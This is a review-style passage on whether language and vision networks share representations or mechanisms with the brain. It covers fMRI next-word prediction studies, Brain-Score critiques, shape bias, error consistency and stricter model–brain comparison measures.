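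Hadidi and colleagues repeated the test that had linked brain scores to next-word prediction, using 36 of the original models and contiguous splits. The correlation remained across all the models, but it came from the difference between static embeddings, which do poorly on both measures, and models that use context, which do better on both. Among the models that use context, next-word prediction performance did not correlate significantly with brain score in any of the three datasets.

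Part of the apparent advantage of models like GPT-2 came from how researchers summarised a model's activity for each sentence. Many used the activity at the last word. This suits left-to-right models, whose activity can reflect the whole sentence only at that point, but works less well for bidirectional models, which use context from both sides of a word. In the Pereira data, left-to-right transformers significantly outscored bidirectional ones in 51% of comparisons using last-word activity, but in fewer than 10% using activity averaged over all the words.

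Other datasets do show a strong link between how well a representation predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) compared 97 representations taken from layers of language models, translation systems and other language software. Using fMRI recordings from five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts, they found a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures.

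But other properties of the representations also correlated with how well they predicted brain activity. Antonello and Huth measured how well each representation could predict the other 96, as a test of how generally useful its information was. This correlated with brain prediction at 0.86. As a deliberately implausible comparison, they also measured how well each representation predicted the internal representations of an English-to-German translation system. This correlated with brain prediction at 0.78, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. A correlation of this kind therefore doesn't show what the brain is trying to do, since the same reasoning would suggest that English speakers understand podcasts by translating them into German.

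Antonello and Huth argue that predicting words is one of many ways to discover useful features of language. A model needs to represent grammar, topic and word meaning to predict the next word, and a translation system needs much the same information. Both will therefore predict activity in a brain that represents these things, whatever the brain uses them for. The same problem arises with vision networks trained to recognise objects.

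They also compared layers within one model. The last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth predicted brain activity better. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex. If the brain represented a prediction of the next word in the way the last layer does, adding that layer should have explained more variance in at least one area.

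Antonello and Huth acknowledge that this does not rule out predictive coding. The brain may predict ideas instead of particular words, or use prediction only while learning. fMRI may also be too slow to detect a prediction that lasts a fraction of a second. They claim that the scores would look much the same whether or not the brain predicts words.

Goldstein and colleagues found that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word arrives, which seemed to be the strongest remaining evidence. This could happen without the brain predicting anything, because neighbouring words are related. Suppose that a feature of one word correlates at 0.5 with the same feature of the next word, and that a brain area responds only to the current word, with its response correlating at 0.6 with that word's feature. The next word's feature will then correlate with the present response at 0.5 × 0.6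 = 0.3.

As Antonello (2026) describes in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Schönmann and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the same analysis to systems that cannot predict, including a representation of the story's sound. These systems showed the same apparent signs of prediction as the brain. Earlier researchers had used a correction that removes the information neighbouring word embeddings share, but it did not solve the problem. Brain activity before a word may still contain a real prediction, but this method cannot distinguish it from the ordinary structure of language.

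### The same story in three languages

Some doubts about shared computation remain even with a large dataset and unshuffled splits. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed fMRI recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*: 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Each version lasted over an hour and a half and was divided into nine parts. They fitted the regression on eight parts and tested it on the ninth, so that no moment in the test part had neighbours in the training data.

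The main language model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer. It predicted activity in many of the same areas in all three languages, including temporal and frontal regions long associated with language and several structures below the cortex. Models trained on a single language gave similar maps. However, the correlations were low, and none exceeded 0.04 when averaged over large brain networks.

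If the model processed language in the same order as the brain, early layers should best predict areas that handle sound, and later layers should best predict areas that handle meaning. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. In most of the 416 regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity, and the layer that best predicted a region often differed between languages. Similarity between the layers does not explain this, because their activity, as measured by CKA, became steadily less similar the further apart they were. All the layers may keep some information that predicts brain activity, while much else changes from layer to layer.

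Of two other models tested in English, GPT-2 showed similarly little difference between layers. Mistral, which is newer and larger, showed clearer differences, but only in some regions and again without a steady progression from sound to meaning. Some earlier studies found a match between layers and cortical areas, and recordings with better timing than fMRI may be more sensitive to it. Yang and colleagues therefore reject only a simple one-to-one match that fMRI should be able to detect.

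They also compared multilingual BERT with FastText, a set of static embeddings. FastText predicted the brain as well as BERT or slightly better in all three languages. Because the two models differ in training data and vocabulary as well as in their use of context, the researchers also used the English data to compare BERT's last layer with its own input layer, which contains no information from neighbouring words. The last layer explained additional variance in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input layer explained no additional variance in any region. Context therefore added information, but these regions were not mainly the ones that researchers expect to process context.

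The design may have understated how much context improves prediction. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and *The Little Prince* is a simple story. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which mostly processes sound. Some of the prediction there may come from the timing of the words, which BERT and FastText capture equally well.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tested whether prediction could explain the differences that did exist between layers' brain scores. They used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, which is high when the word is unexpected. BERT's average surprisal fell from layer to layer, but the brain scores did not follow this pattern. They also did not match a measure of how much each layer compresses its information.

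### A test that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher standard. Jia's framework, L-PACT, has four tests:

1. The model's activity must predict held-out brain recordings better than a simple baseline and better than every severe control. These controls include random numbers with as many dimensions as the model, the model's own activity shifted in time, and its activity for text with the words in a different order.
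2. The model's relationships to different recording sites must resemble the relationships among the sites themselves.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as surprisal or sentence boundaries, must mainly harm the predictions that should depend on it.
4. The model's score must come reasonably close to the reliability of the brain recordings.

A result must pass all four tests and repeat across recordings, so a high prediction score cannot make up for failing another test. Jia applied the tests to six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and three main datasets. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed any of the tests. L-PACT labels all of them "control-explained", meaning the controls did at least as well as the model.

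Jia checked whether L-PACT could give a positive result, since a test that nothing passes might be impossible to pass. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four tests. Jia also used brain recordings in place of the model. In one dataset, they passed the second test when compared with another recording from the same person. In another, recordings from different people failed that test. Jia did not run the brain recordings through the first and third tests, so it is unclear whether even a second human brain could pass all four.

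A bigger problem is that in most comparisons the models showed no apparent alignment for the severe controls to explain. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive raw score, meaning that the model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. The model beat the simple baseline in 196 comparisons, but in at least 161 of those its raw score was zero or below, so it was only less bad than the baseline.

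Most of the evidence also came from one magnetoencephalography (MEG) dataset, which was used in 134 of the 146 combined comparisons. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. L-PACT is useful as a list of what a strong claim about shared mechanism would need, but Jia limits the negative result to the models and data in the study. That result provides little evidence about datasets in which language models predict the brain well.

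### What survives the controls

Some of the best evidence in favour of language models comes from critics such as Hadidi and colleagues. When they used contiguous splits, models that use context still outscored static embeddings in all three of the original datasets. They also note that studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict words better have higher brain scores, although the overall evidence is mixed.

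Newer work supports this with much larger models. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* tested how well models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters predicted ECoG recordings from epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. Different model families learn from different text, so the researchers also compared four models from one family, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Larger models predicted the recordings better.

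More training text therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. But a larger model both predicts words better and represents more features of every kind, so this result is consistent with both Antonello and Huth's explanation and the idea that brains and models both predict words. In vision models, too, layers with more independent dimensions tend to predict brain activity better.

The regression might also rely on a few idiosyncratic directions in a language model that happen to track brain responses but play little role in the model. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) tests this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features form a hierarchy, so the researchers could separate the model's primary, general features from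 its idiosyncratic ones. They also added surprisal as a separate feature. The general features were the ones that predicted brain responses.

This is stronger evidence of a match than a high score alone, because it shows that the prediction relies on a central part of what the model represents. It resembles Chen and Bonner's finding about widely shared dimensions in vision networks. But a general feature may be one that any system needs to handle language, so the result is more about shared content than shared processing steps.

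Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether the scores depend on language by comparing language models with three transformers trained on proteins. Like some of the language models, the protein models had learned to fill in missing items in a sequence. Their brain scores were 0.03 or lower, while the weakest language model scored 0.23. Parra also reduced the brain data to 50 dimensions and found that the main results held, so the results did not depend on the very large number of voxels.

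The protein models show that not every large transformer gets a high score, but they are a weak control for the problems that Feghhi and colleagues found. Parra used sentences from one of the same Pereira experiments, with no baseline for sentence length or position. The paper describes ordinary five-fold splits and does not mention keeping sentences from the same passage in the same fold.

The untrained models of 2021 had not been trained on language either, yet they scored well above chance. The protein models may therefore have failed because they couldn't represent English words, not because they lacked training on language. Parra also found that removing the code for word position lowered scores by up to 0.4, and took this as a sign that sentence structure matters. But that code also gives the model information about sentence length, which alone predicts some of the brain response to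 these sentences.

### Shared features and unproven computations

The best-supported similarity is in word meaning. Static embeddings predict brain activity in several datasets and three languages, including when researchers hold out whole passages or long stretches of a story. Adding information from the surrounding words improves the predictions, but how much depends on the data. The improvement is small in the Pereira experiments and limited to some brain regions for *The Little Prince*. These results are evidence for shared information, one of the five claims that "works like the brain" can cover.

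The evidence for shared computation is much weaker. Researchers have not shown that the brain's language areas are optimized to predict the next word, that they process language in the same order as a transformer's layers, or that the transformer design resembles the brain. These ideas could still be true, but the scores that once seemed to support them have other explanations.

High scores also don't show whether a model combines words into the meaning of a sentence. "The horse rides the astronaut" and "the astronaut rides the horse" have the same average static word embedding because they contain the same words, but people know at once that they mean different things. A model that captured only the words could still predict much of the brain's response to ordinary text, where the words alone usually make it obvious who is doing what to whom.

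*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* uses representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare language models with people's brain responses to sentences, controlling for sentence length. It also tests a model based on VerbNet, a database of verbs and the roles that go with them, such as the one who acts and the one acted on. In Meta's Llama 3, only layers 2 and 3 had a slightly positive correlation with the brain data, close to the VerbNet model's. From layer 4 onwards, the correlations were negative.

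Llama 3 may still represent who does what to whom. Other information in its layers could obscure the match in RSA, and a fitted regression might find it. But the result shows that a language model can handle sentences well and still arrange them differently from the brain. Researchers can test the link between model and brain more directly by removing the brain-predicting information from a model, or by using a model to choose sentences that it predicts will strongly activate the brain's language areas.

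## Do high-scoring networks behave as people do in psychological experiments?

A predictivity score on ordinary photographs or stories cannot show which features a network shares with the brain. Psychologists test which features people rely on by changing one property of an image and measuring how perception changes. If a network shares human visual mechanisms, it should respond to the same change in the same way. Bowers and colleagues argue that networks mostly fail to do so, however high their scores. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2023 along with replies from other researchers, including founders of Brain-Score.

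### The argument against ranking by prediction

Bowers and colleagues' criticism of prediction-based experiments applies even to how Brain-Score uses some data from controlled experiments. Brain-Score includes results from Geirhos and colleagues (2021), who altered images in 17 ways, for example by reducing them to edges or silhouettes, to find out what people and networks rely on. Brain-Score averages the results across all 17, so the score does not show the effect of any one alteration.

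Averaging can hide differences. Suppose, for example, that people recognise 90% of intact objects but only 50% of objects with rearranged parts.

| | Intact | Rearranged | Drop | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 50% | 40 points | |
| Network A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Network B | 65% | 25% | 40 points | 25 points |

Network A is closer to people on average and would rank higher, but rearranging the parts has no effect on it. Rearranging them affects Network B exactly as it affects people, though Network B recognises fewer objects.

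Bowers and colleagues propose using severe tests instead, a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a model would very probably fail if it were wrong in the respect that matters. Predicting responses to photographs is not a severe test of whether a network uses shape, because a network that uses texture can pass it. Bowers and colleagues also want models to account for many kinds of results, since several mechanisms may explain one finding but few will explain a wide range of them.

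The neural evidence was also limited. At the time, Brain-Score's IT ranking used five studies, which had recorded from only three monkeys in total and shown them two very similar sets of images. Researchers now have more data, but extra recordings do not show which features produce a score.

Ranking models by prediction also limits which theories can be compared. Brain-Score can rank only image-computable models, which take the pixels of any photograph as input. Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people recognise an object from simple parts and the relations between them. In 1992 Hummel and Biederman built this theory into a neural network called JIM, which reproduces several findings about human recognition. But JIM works only on simple line drawings, so Brain-Score cannot rank it.

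Another objection is that two systems with the same ability may work differently because they acquired it by different routes. Cao and Yamins's defence depends on the idea that a hard task leads brains and networks to similar solutions. But the top-ranked networks learned to classify objects, whereas human vision evolved under many pressures, each acting on the results of earlier ones. Bowers and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lehman and Stanley used simulated evolution to produce walking robots. Robots selected only for new behaviour walked further than robots selected for distance. In related work, selecting for novelty also produced different internal representations.

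### Shape, texture and parts

People recognise objects mainly by shape. Adults classify line drawings as quickly as colour photographs, and infants can recognise line drawings the first time they see them. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People call this image a cat. A standard network classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three labels. CORnet-S also classifies mostly by texture.

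Different training can make networks rely more on shape, but they may use local shape where people mainly use overall shape. Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes in two ways. Making the outline jagged destroys its local detail but keeps the overall shape, while rearranging the parts does the reverse. People do better with the jagged outlines, but the networks did better with the rearranged parts.

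Malhotra and colleagues tested whether a preference for shape carries over to new objects. They taught a 50-layer network to rely on shape, froze every layer except the last, and trained it on new objects that differed both in shape and in a simpler feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network used the simpler feature. People who learned the same objects relied on shape and could not learn some of the simpler features.

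People are also very sensitive to how parts fit together. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught volunteers to identify objects made of a few connected lines, then showed them two kinds of variant. In one, a single line moved from above its neighbour to below it, which changed few pixels but altered the relation between the lines. In the other, two lines moved, which changed more pixels but no relations. Across five experiments, people often mistook the variant with unchanged relations for the original object, but rarely the one with an altered relation. Networks mistook both for the original, even after explicit training on such relations.

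### Grouping and crowding

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century showed that people perceive patterns among the elements of a scene as well as the elements themselves. Pomerantz and Portillo measured this with two images that each contain one dot, in different places. Adding the same element to both images provides no information by itself, but it can create a new difference between them, such as the orientation of the line that two dots suggest. People told the images apart faster with the added element.

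Biscione and Bowers gave such images to networks, including some with high Brain-Scores. The addition made the networks' activity more similar, the opposite of the human result. The networks were somewhat sensitive to closure, the tendency to see an incomplete outline as a whole shape, but only in their later layers, whereas signs of closure appear early in human visual processing.

A related effect concerns crowding, in which nearby shapes make an object harder to identify. In one version, people see two short vertical lines, one above the other, and say whether the top one is shifted to the left or right. Drawing a square around the lines makes this much harder. But adding a row of squares on either side makes it easier again, because the squares group together and the lines stand out.

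A system that only pooled nearby features would get worse with every added square. Standard networks do not reproduce uncrowding, in which people's performance improves when squares are added. A model by Stephen Grossberg and colleagues, which has circuits designed for grouping, reproduces some of it.

### Errors on the same images

Two systems may be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, using more than a million responses from people and five monkeys. The study came from DiCarlo's own laboratory, and Brain-Score uses the study's human data.

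When results were averaged over many images of each object, networks confused the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did. On individual images, every network tested differed significantly from both. For example, people and a network may mistake dogs for bears equally often but on different pictures of dogs. The size, position, pose and contrast of the object did not account for the mismatch, and simple changes to the networks did not remove it.

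Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argued that common measures of behavioural similarity were too generous, partly because two accurate observers will agree on most images anyway. Their measure, error consistency, uses Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

$$E = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two observers' accuracies, $A$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $E$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50.

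Geirhos and colleagues found error consistency close to zero between people and a range of networks. CORnet-S did no better, although it had one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. Bowers and colleagues found that the ten networks then at the top of Brain-Score had an error consistency with people of only 0.17 on images reduced to edges, which people identify easily.

### Images that match only for the network

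The tests so far start with a human effect and look for it in a network. Tests that use model metamers start with the network instead. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. To make a model metamer, researchers start with random noise and adjust it until one layer of a network responds just as it does to a particular photograph. If the network discards the same information as human vision, people should recognise the same object in both images.

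In 2019, Feather, Durango and colleagues tested image and sound networks using metamers, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. People could recognise metamers made from early layers but not those made from the deepest layers. The deepest layers therefore responded in nearly the same way to inputs that people perceive as very different.

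A predictivity score based on photographs can easily miss such a mismatch. For example, a layer that keeps only the total amount of each texture would respond identically to a cat and to scattered patches of the cat, but ordinary photographs show only the whole cat.

### The case for keeping networks at the centre

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, defend deep networks as the leading models of the ventral stream. They write that none is perfect, but that some predict neural responses at several stages moderately well and difficult behavioural data to some extent. They also say that Bowers and colleagues offer nothing better. A classic psychological model typically explains one effect with a few hand-made stimuli, which cover almost none of the images a person might see. DiCarlo and colleagues doubt that many separate explanations of this kind will ever add up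 to a theory of vision.

They also argue that Brain-Score can incorporate the psychological evidence, because any pattern of behaviour in the experiments can become a benchmark. The platform's team had begun converting the studies that Bowers and colleagues cite. The first benchmark came from Baker and Elder's experiment on how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, and some networks scored within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two of the other cited studies had tested only networks, so they could not show a difference from people without new human data. Three more had used measures such as reaction time, which networks had no standard way to predict.

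There is good reason to require that a model work from images. The theory that people recognise objects by their parts, for example, must also explain how the visual system finds those parts in a photograph. A modeller who supplies a neat line drawing has already done much of that work. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, add that image-computable models are easier to prove wrong because they make a prediction for every possible image. Researchers could discover metamers and other failures only because networks accept any image.

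Golan and colleagues also deny that a list of failures counts against networks in general. Networks can in principle approximate any dynamical system, so they are a language for stating hypotheses, and each trained network is one hypothesis. When researchers discovered that networks rely on texture, they developed training methods that reduce this reliance. Golan and colleagues see this as a sign of a healthy research programme, in which better models replace those that fail. They want models that account for both kinds of evidence, because controlled experiments address precise questions but may miss what makes natural vision difficult.

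Wichmann et al. (2023) likewise note that networks used to do poorly on distorted images, but some now match or outperform people on many distortions. Some newer networks also rely on shape about as strongly as people do.

### The reply from Bowers and colleagues

In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want researchers to abandon networks. Their original article lists four ways forward, and the first is to keep working with standard networks but change their design and training to account for psychological results. They object to relying on this approach alone. They also acknowledge that networks trained without labels reproduce some human illusions about how glossy a surface is, and that networks trained on ImageNet are sensitive to several shape properties that Biederman's theory treats as important.

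They call the ability to identify photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". A model's purpose is to explain, and simple models have explained some findings that networks have not. An objection in one commentary was that a model of crowding typically cannot explain how the brain fills in missing parts of an image, and a model of filling-in typically cannot explain crowding. Bowers and colleagues answer that current networks explain neither. They also point out that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, has turned to designs that represent objects as wholes made of parts.

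Bowers and colleagues welcome the plan to add psychological tests to Brain-Score but question how the platform will score them. Baker and Elder had concluded that the four networks they tested, including CORnet, failed to use the arrangement of parts as people do. The platform's team may have found better networks, or its score may measure overall agreement instead of the effect of rearranging the parts. In the invented example above, only the size of the drop would identify the right network. Bowers and colleagues have built their own suite, MindSet, in which each experiment tests a specific hypothesis about how a network processes images.

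The two sides are partly answering different questions. DiCarlo and colleagues can be right that networks are the best available models of how people recognise objects in photographs, since no other model can do the task at all. But the best available model may still have the wrong mechanism. Golan and colleagues' argument also limits what a high score can show. If networks are a language that can express any mechanism, one network's failure doesn't refute networks in general, but one network's success doesn't confirm them either. A claim about shared mechanism therefore has to be about a particular network, and that network's failures count against the claim.

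### How newer models do

Most of the networks in this debate date from before 2023, and newer ones do much better on shape bias and error consistency. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used the 17 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Shape bias is the share of choices that match an image's shape, out of all choices that match either its shape or its texture. People score 0.96. Imagen, Google's image generator, scores 0.99 when researchers use it as a classifier, and a large version of OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions, scores 0.60.

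A high shape bias is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measure leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. On the 1,200 test images, a network that chose the shape for 90, the texture for 10 and something else for the other 1,100 would have a shape bias of 0.90. The measure also cannot distinguish overall shape from local pieces of outline, so a high score is not evidence against the findings of Baker and colleagues.

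Some researchers had suggested that Imagen resembles people because it learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They tested whether losing detail was enough to make a network resemble people by blurring the images they gave to OpenCLIP, without retraining it.

| Model | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
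| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 |

Blurring also raised OpenCLIP's shape bias. The best result halved the remaining gap to the consistency between two people, which implies that human consistency is about 0.43. Wolff and colleagues explain that human vision loses fine detail when an image appears only briefly, and that the best blur roughly matches this loss. Part of the earlier difference between networks and people therefore came from the visual detail available to them rather than from how they recognised objects. But the result also shows that a simple filter can make a network's errors much more like people's without changing what the network has learned.

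Very high accuracy also limits a model's $\kappa$. Suppose people are right on 80% of images and a model on 95%. Even if the model errs only where people do, the two agree on 85% of images. Chance agreement is 77%, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.08 / 0.23 ≈ 0.35. A low $\kappa$ for such a model may partly reflect its accuracy, so researchers need to consider $\kappa$ and accuracy together.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared the errors of 45 models with those of people. The models included 23 commercial ones whose internal workings are not public. On 80 filled silhouettes, 34 of the models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people in their errors as people are with one another. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the consistency between people. Accuracy and error consistency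 correlated at only 0.38 across the models, so more accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors.

The same models also took three tests of grouping by similarity. In one, they chose the odd one out among three coloured marks, and in another, among three photographed objects. Ten of the commercial models did better than the best ordinary vision network on the objects, and eight did so on the colours. None of the seven smaller open models that combine vision and language did better on the objects than guessing by position would. In the third test, the models had to report how many colours were in a field of dots. People get worse at separating colours somewhere between six and twelve colours, but no family of models showed the same limit.

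The rankings on the four tasks correlated weakly to moderately, from 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that resembles people on one task may not do so on another. Athreya and Malladi caution that matching behaviour does not imply matching mechanisms.

The claims that networks in general prefer texture and that they share almost none of people's errors are therefore out of date. It is less clear whether the findings about relations between parts, uncrowding and grouping by orientation or proximity still hold. Neither of these 2026 studies tests them, and recognizing a filled silhouette does not require a model to complete a broken outline. The failures hold for the networks that researchers tested, but testing is needed to show whether the newest models share them. The criticism of averaging still holds because it does not depend on the age of the models.

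### Do psychological fit and predictivity rise together?

If brain-predictivity scores and psychological experiments both measured similarity to human vision, networks that did well on one should tend to do well on the other. Individual cases suggest that they don't. CORnet-S had one of the highest scores on Brain-Score but relied on texture and made errors unlike those of people. PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, reproduces some visual illusions and other psychological findings better than standard networks. But it ranked 177th of 216 on Brain-Score when Bowers and colleagues checked.

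Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) made a broader comparison in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, testing 32 networks for 15 effects known from human perception or monkey neurons. For most of the effects, they compared distances between activity patterns in a late layer. For example, people find an image more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its upside-down reflection, so the network's activity pattern for the image should be closer to the pattern for the mirror image.

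All the networks showed this mirror effect, but almost none showed the human sensitivity to three-dimensional shape. Whether networks showed other effects depended on their design or training. Among networks trained on ImageNet, only basic vision transformers came close to people's preference for overall over local shape. Success on the mirror effect may mean little, because left-right reflections are more common than upside-down ones in everyday scenes, and Bowers and colleagues suspect that any system that learns from natural images would show the effect.

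The test included several networks built to resemble the brain. The composite score in the table is higher when a network shows effects close to the size measured in people or monkeys, and lower when the effects go in the opposite direction.

| Network | Effects present | Rank on the composite |
|---|---|---|
| VOneCORnet-S | 7 | 1 |
| Inception v3 | 10 | 2 |
| ResNet-101 | 9 | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 12 |
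| CORnet-S | 8 | 17 |
| VOneResNet-50 | 5 | 25 |

The two VOne networks have the V1-like first stage that improves prediction of V1. CORnet-S ranks 16 places higher with this stage than without it, but ResNet-50 ranks 13 places lower. A change that improves neural prediction therefore had no consistent effect on psychological fit. Rajesh and colleagues warn against treating their composite as a target because the relative importance of the effects is unknown. They do not report how the composite correlates with Brain-Score.

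Three of these networks also appear in the 2018 Brain-Score results. CORnet-S predicted IT best, followed by ResNet-101 and VGG-19. On the composite, ResNet-101 comes first, followed by CORnet-S and VGG-19. Three networks are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Results from larger networks give some evidence that neural and behavioural scores can diverge. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, behavioural scores kept rising with more training after neural scores had nearly levelled off. The gains in shape bias and error consistency also came partly from very large models and datasets. To settle the question, researchers would need to give many networks both kinds of test and score each psychological effect separately. They could not include the four models that matched people's errors on silhouettes, because predictivity scores require access to a model's internal activity, which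 the companies that own these four do not provide.

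## Do stricter comparisons with brains give better evidence of shared mechanism?

Psychological experiments make a high score harder to get by changing the stimuli. Researchers can also keep the same stimuli and make the comparison between model and brain stricter. The natural standard is a comparison between two brains, because two monkeys presumably recognise objects by much the same mechanism. Such comparisons can show how high a model should score, what kind of mapping to allow, and what other relationships the model should reproduce.

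### Another brain as the standard

A machine passes Alan Turing's test if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Feather and colleagues propose a NeuroAI Turing Test, which applies this idea to internal activity as well as behaviour. A model passes if it differs from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another.

The researcher chooses a measure of distance, $\mathcal{M}$, and computes two sets of numbers:

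$$\Delta_{\text{brain}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

Here $X_i$ contains the responses of subject $i$, and $X_m$ contains the model's activity for the same stimuli. The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances.

Between-subject consistency is usually an easier standard to meet than the noise ceiling, which includes response patterns specific to one individual. For example, if a model predicts a monkey's neurons with a correlation of 0.63 and the noise ceiling is 0.82, the model reaches 77% of the ceiling. If another monkey's neural responses predict the same neurons with a correlation of 0.70, the model reaches 90% of the between-subject consistency.

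Feather and colleagues estimate that models already reach about 90% of this between-subject consistency for monkey IT responses to the object images in Brain-Score's main IT benchmark and for human fMRI responses to natural images, with a similar figure for mouse visual cortex. They see little room left for improvement on the monkey dataset and want researchers to move to harder datasets instead of competing for small gains. Models are still far below the between-subject level in monkey frontal cortex, and clear gaps remain in hearing and language.

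Models can saturate a benchmark without having nearly the right mechanism. In Han and colleagues' substitution tests, CORnet-S sometimes predicted a ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did, so by the between-subject standard it would have counted as a ResNet18.

The test is also lenient when there are few subjects. Two monkeys, with one number for each comparison, give at most two distances between brains and two between the model and the brains. Four numbers can split into two pairs in only six ways, so a rank test cannot give a probability below 1/6, however badly the model does. A bad model would then be excluded only by the requirement that its distances to the brains be no larger than those between brains. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can set the standard too low, and recommend measuring how between-subject consistency changes with more neurons, stimuli and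 repeats. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolation suggests that this consistency would approach 1 with enough neurons, so a model that meets the standard today might fail it with better recordings.

Noise can make the bar too low in another way. A brain's recorded activity is noisy when it serves as the predictor, but a model's usually is not. Feather and colleagues therefore correct each correlation for two sources of noise:

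$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{c_{\text{prediction}} \times c_{\text{response}}}}$$

The first term under the root is the agreement between predictions from two halves of the trials, and the second is the agreement between the target's responses in the two halves. Suppose one monkey's responses predict another's with a score of 0.45, and a model's activity predicts them with a score of 0.48. If the agreement is 0.81 for the monkey's predictions, 1 for the model's and 0.64 for the target's responses, the corrected scores are 0.45 / 0.72 ≈ 0.63 for the monkey and 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 for the model, which scored higher before correction only because its activity had no noise.

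### What passing means depends on the measure

Feather and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the researcher, and each measure is a different test. When Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos, the results depended heavily on the measure. With linear regression, the best models matched or exceeded the consistency between people in almost all of the 19 visual regions. With RSA, the model with the best overall score, a large version of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, reached 30% to 86% of the between-person level, depending on the region.

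A low RSA score need not mean a different mechanism. *Contravariance Theory* points out that copying units changes RSA without changing what the system can compute. If one system has a unit for roundness and a unit for roughness, and another has nine copies of the roundness unit and one roughness unit, their squared distances between images are

$$\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2$$

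Roundness dominates the second system's distances, so the systems look different under RSA, even though a regression can predict either one perfectly from the other. Electrodes that happen to sample more of one kind of neuron have the same effect.

Regression, RSA and CKA all miss the difference between separate units for roundness and roughness and units that mix the two. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that can detect it by matching individual units. They compare the matching to moving goods between warehouses. Each neuron in one system has an equal share of the goods, each neuron in the other needs an equal share, and transport costs less between neurons that respond alike. The soft matching score comes from the cheapest plan:

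$$s = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ in one system and neuron $j$ in the other, and $P_{ij}$ is the share that goes from $i$ to $j$. If both systems have the same number of neurons, the best plan pairs them one to one. Otherwise some neurons divide their share among several partners. Every neuron must be matched, so a very large network cannot score well just because a few of its units resemble the brain's.

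If roundness and roughness are uncorrelated and vary equally, the separate and mixed systems get a soft matching score of 0.71, while two identical systems get 1. Khosla and Williams found that the responses of single units match better than chance across networks, even in deep layers, and across brains. So the way a brain divides information among its neurons is partly reproducible, and a model that scores well under regression could still get it wrong.

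### Predicting the model from the brain

Standard scores measure how well a model predicts the brain, which favours models with many features. If images vary in 100 features and a brain area responds to only 10 of them, a model that represents all 100 predicts the area perfectly, but the area predicts only 10% of the model's variance. Two brains with the same 10 features would predict each other perfectly.

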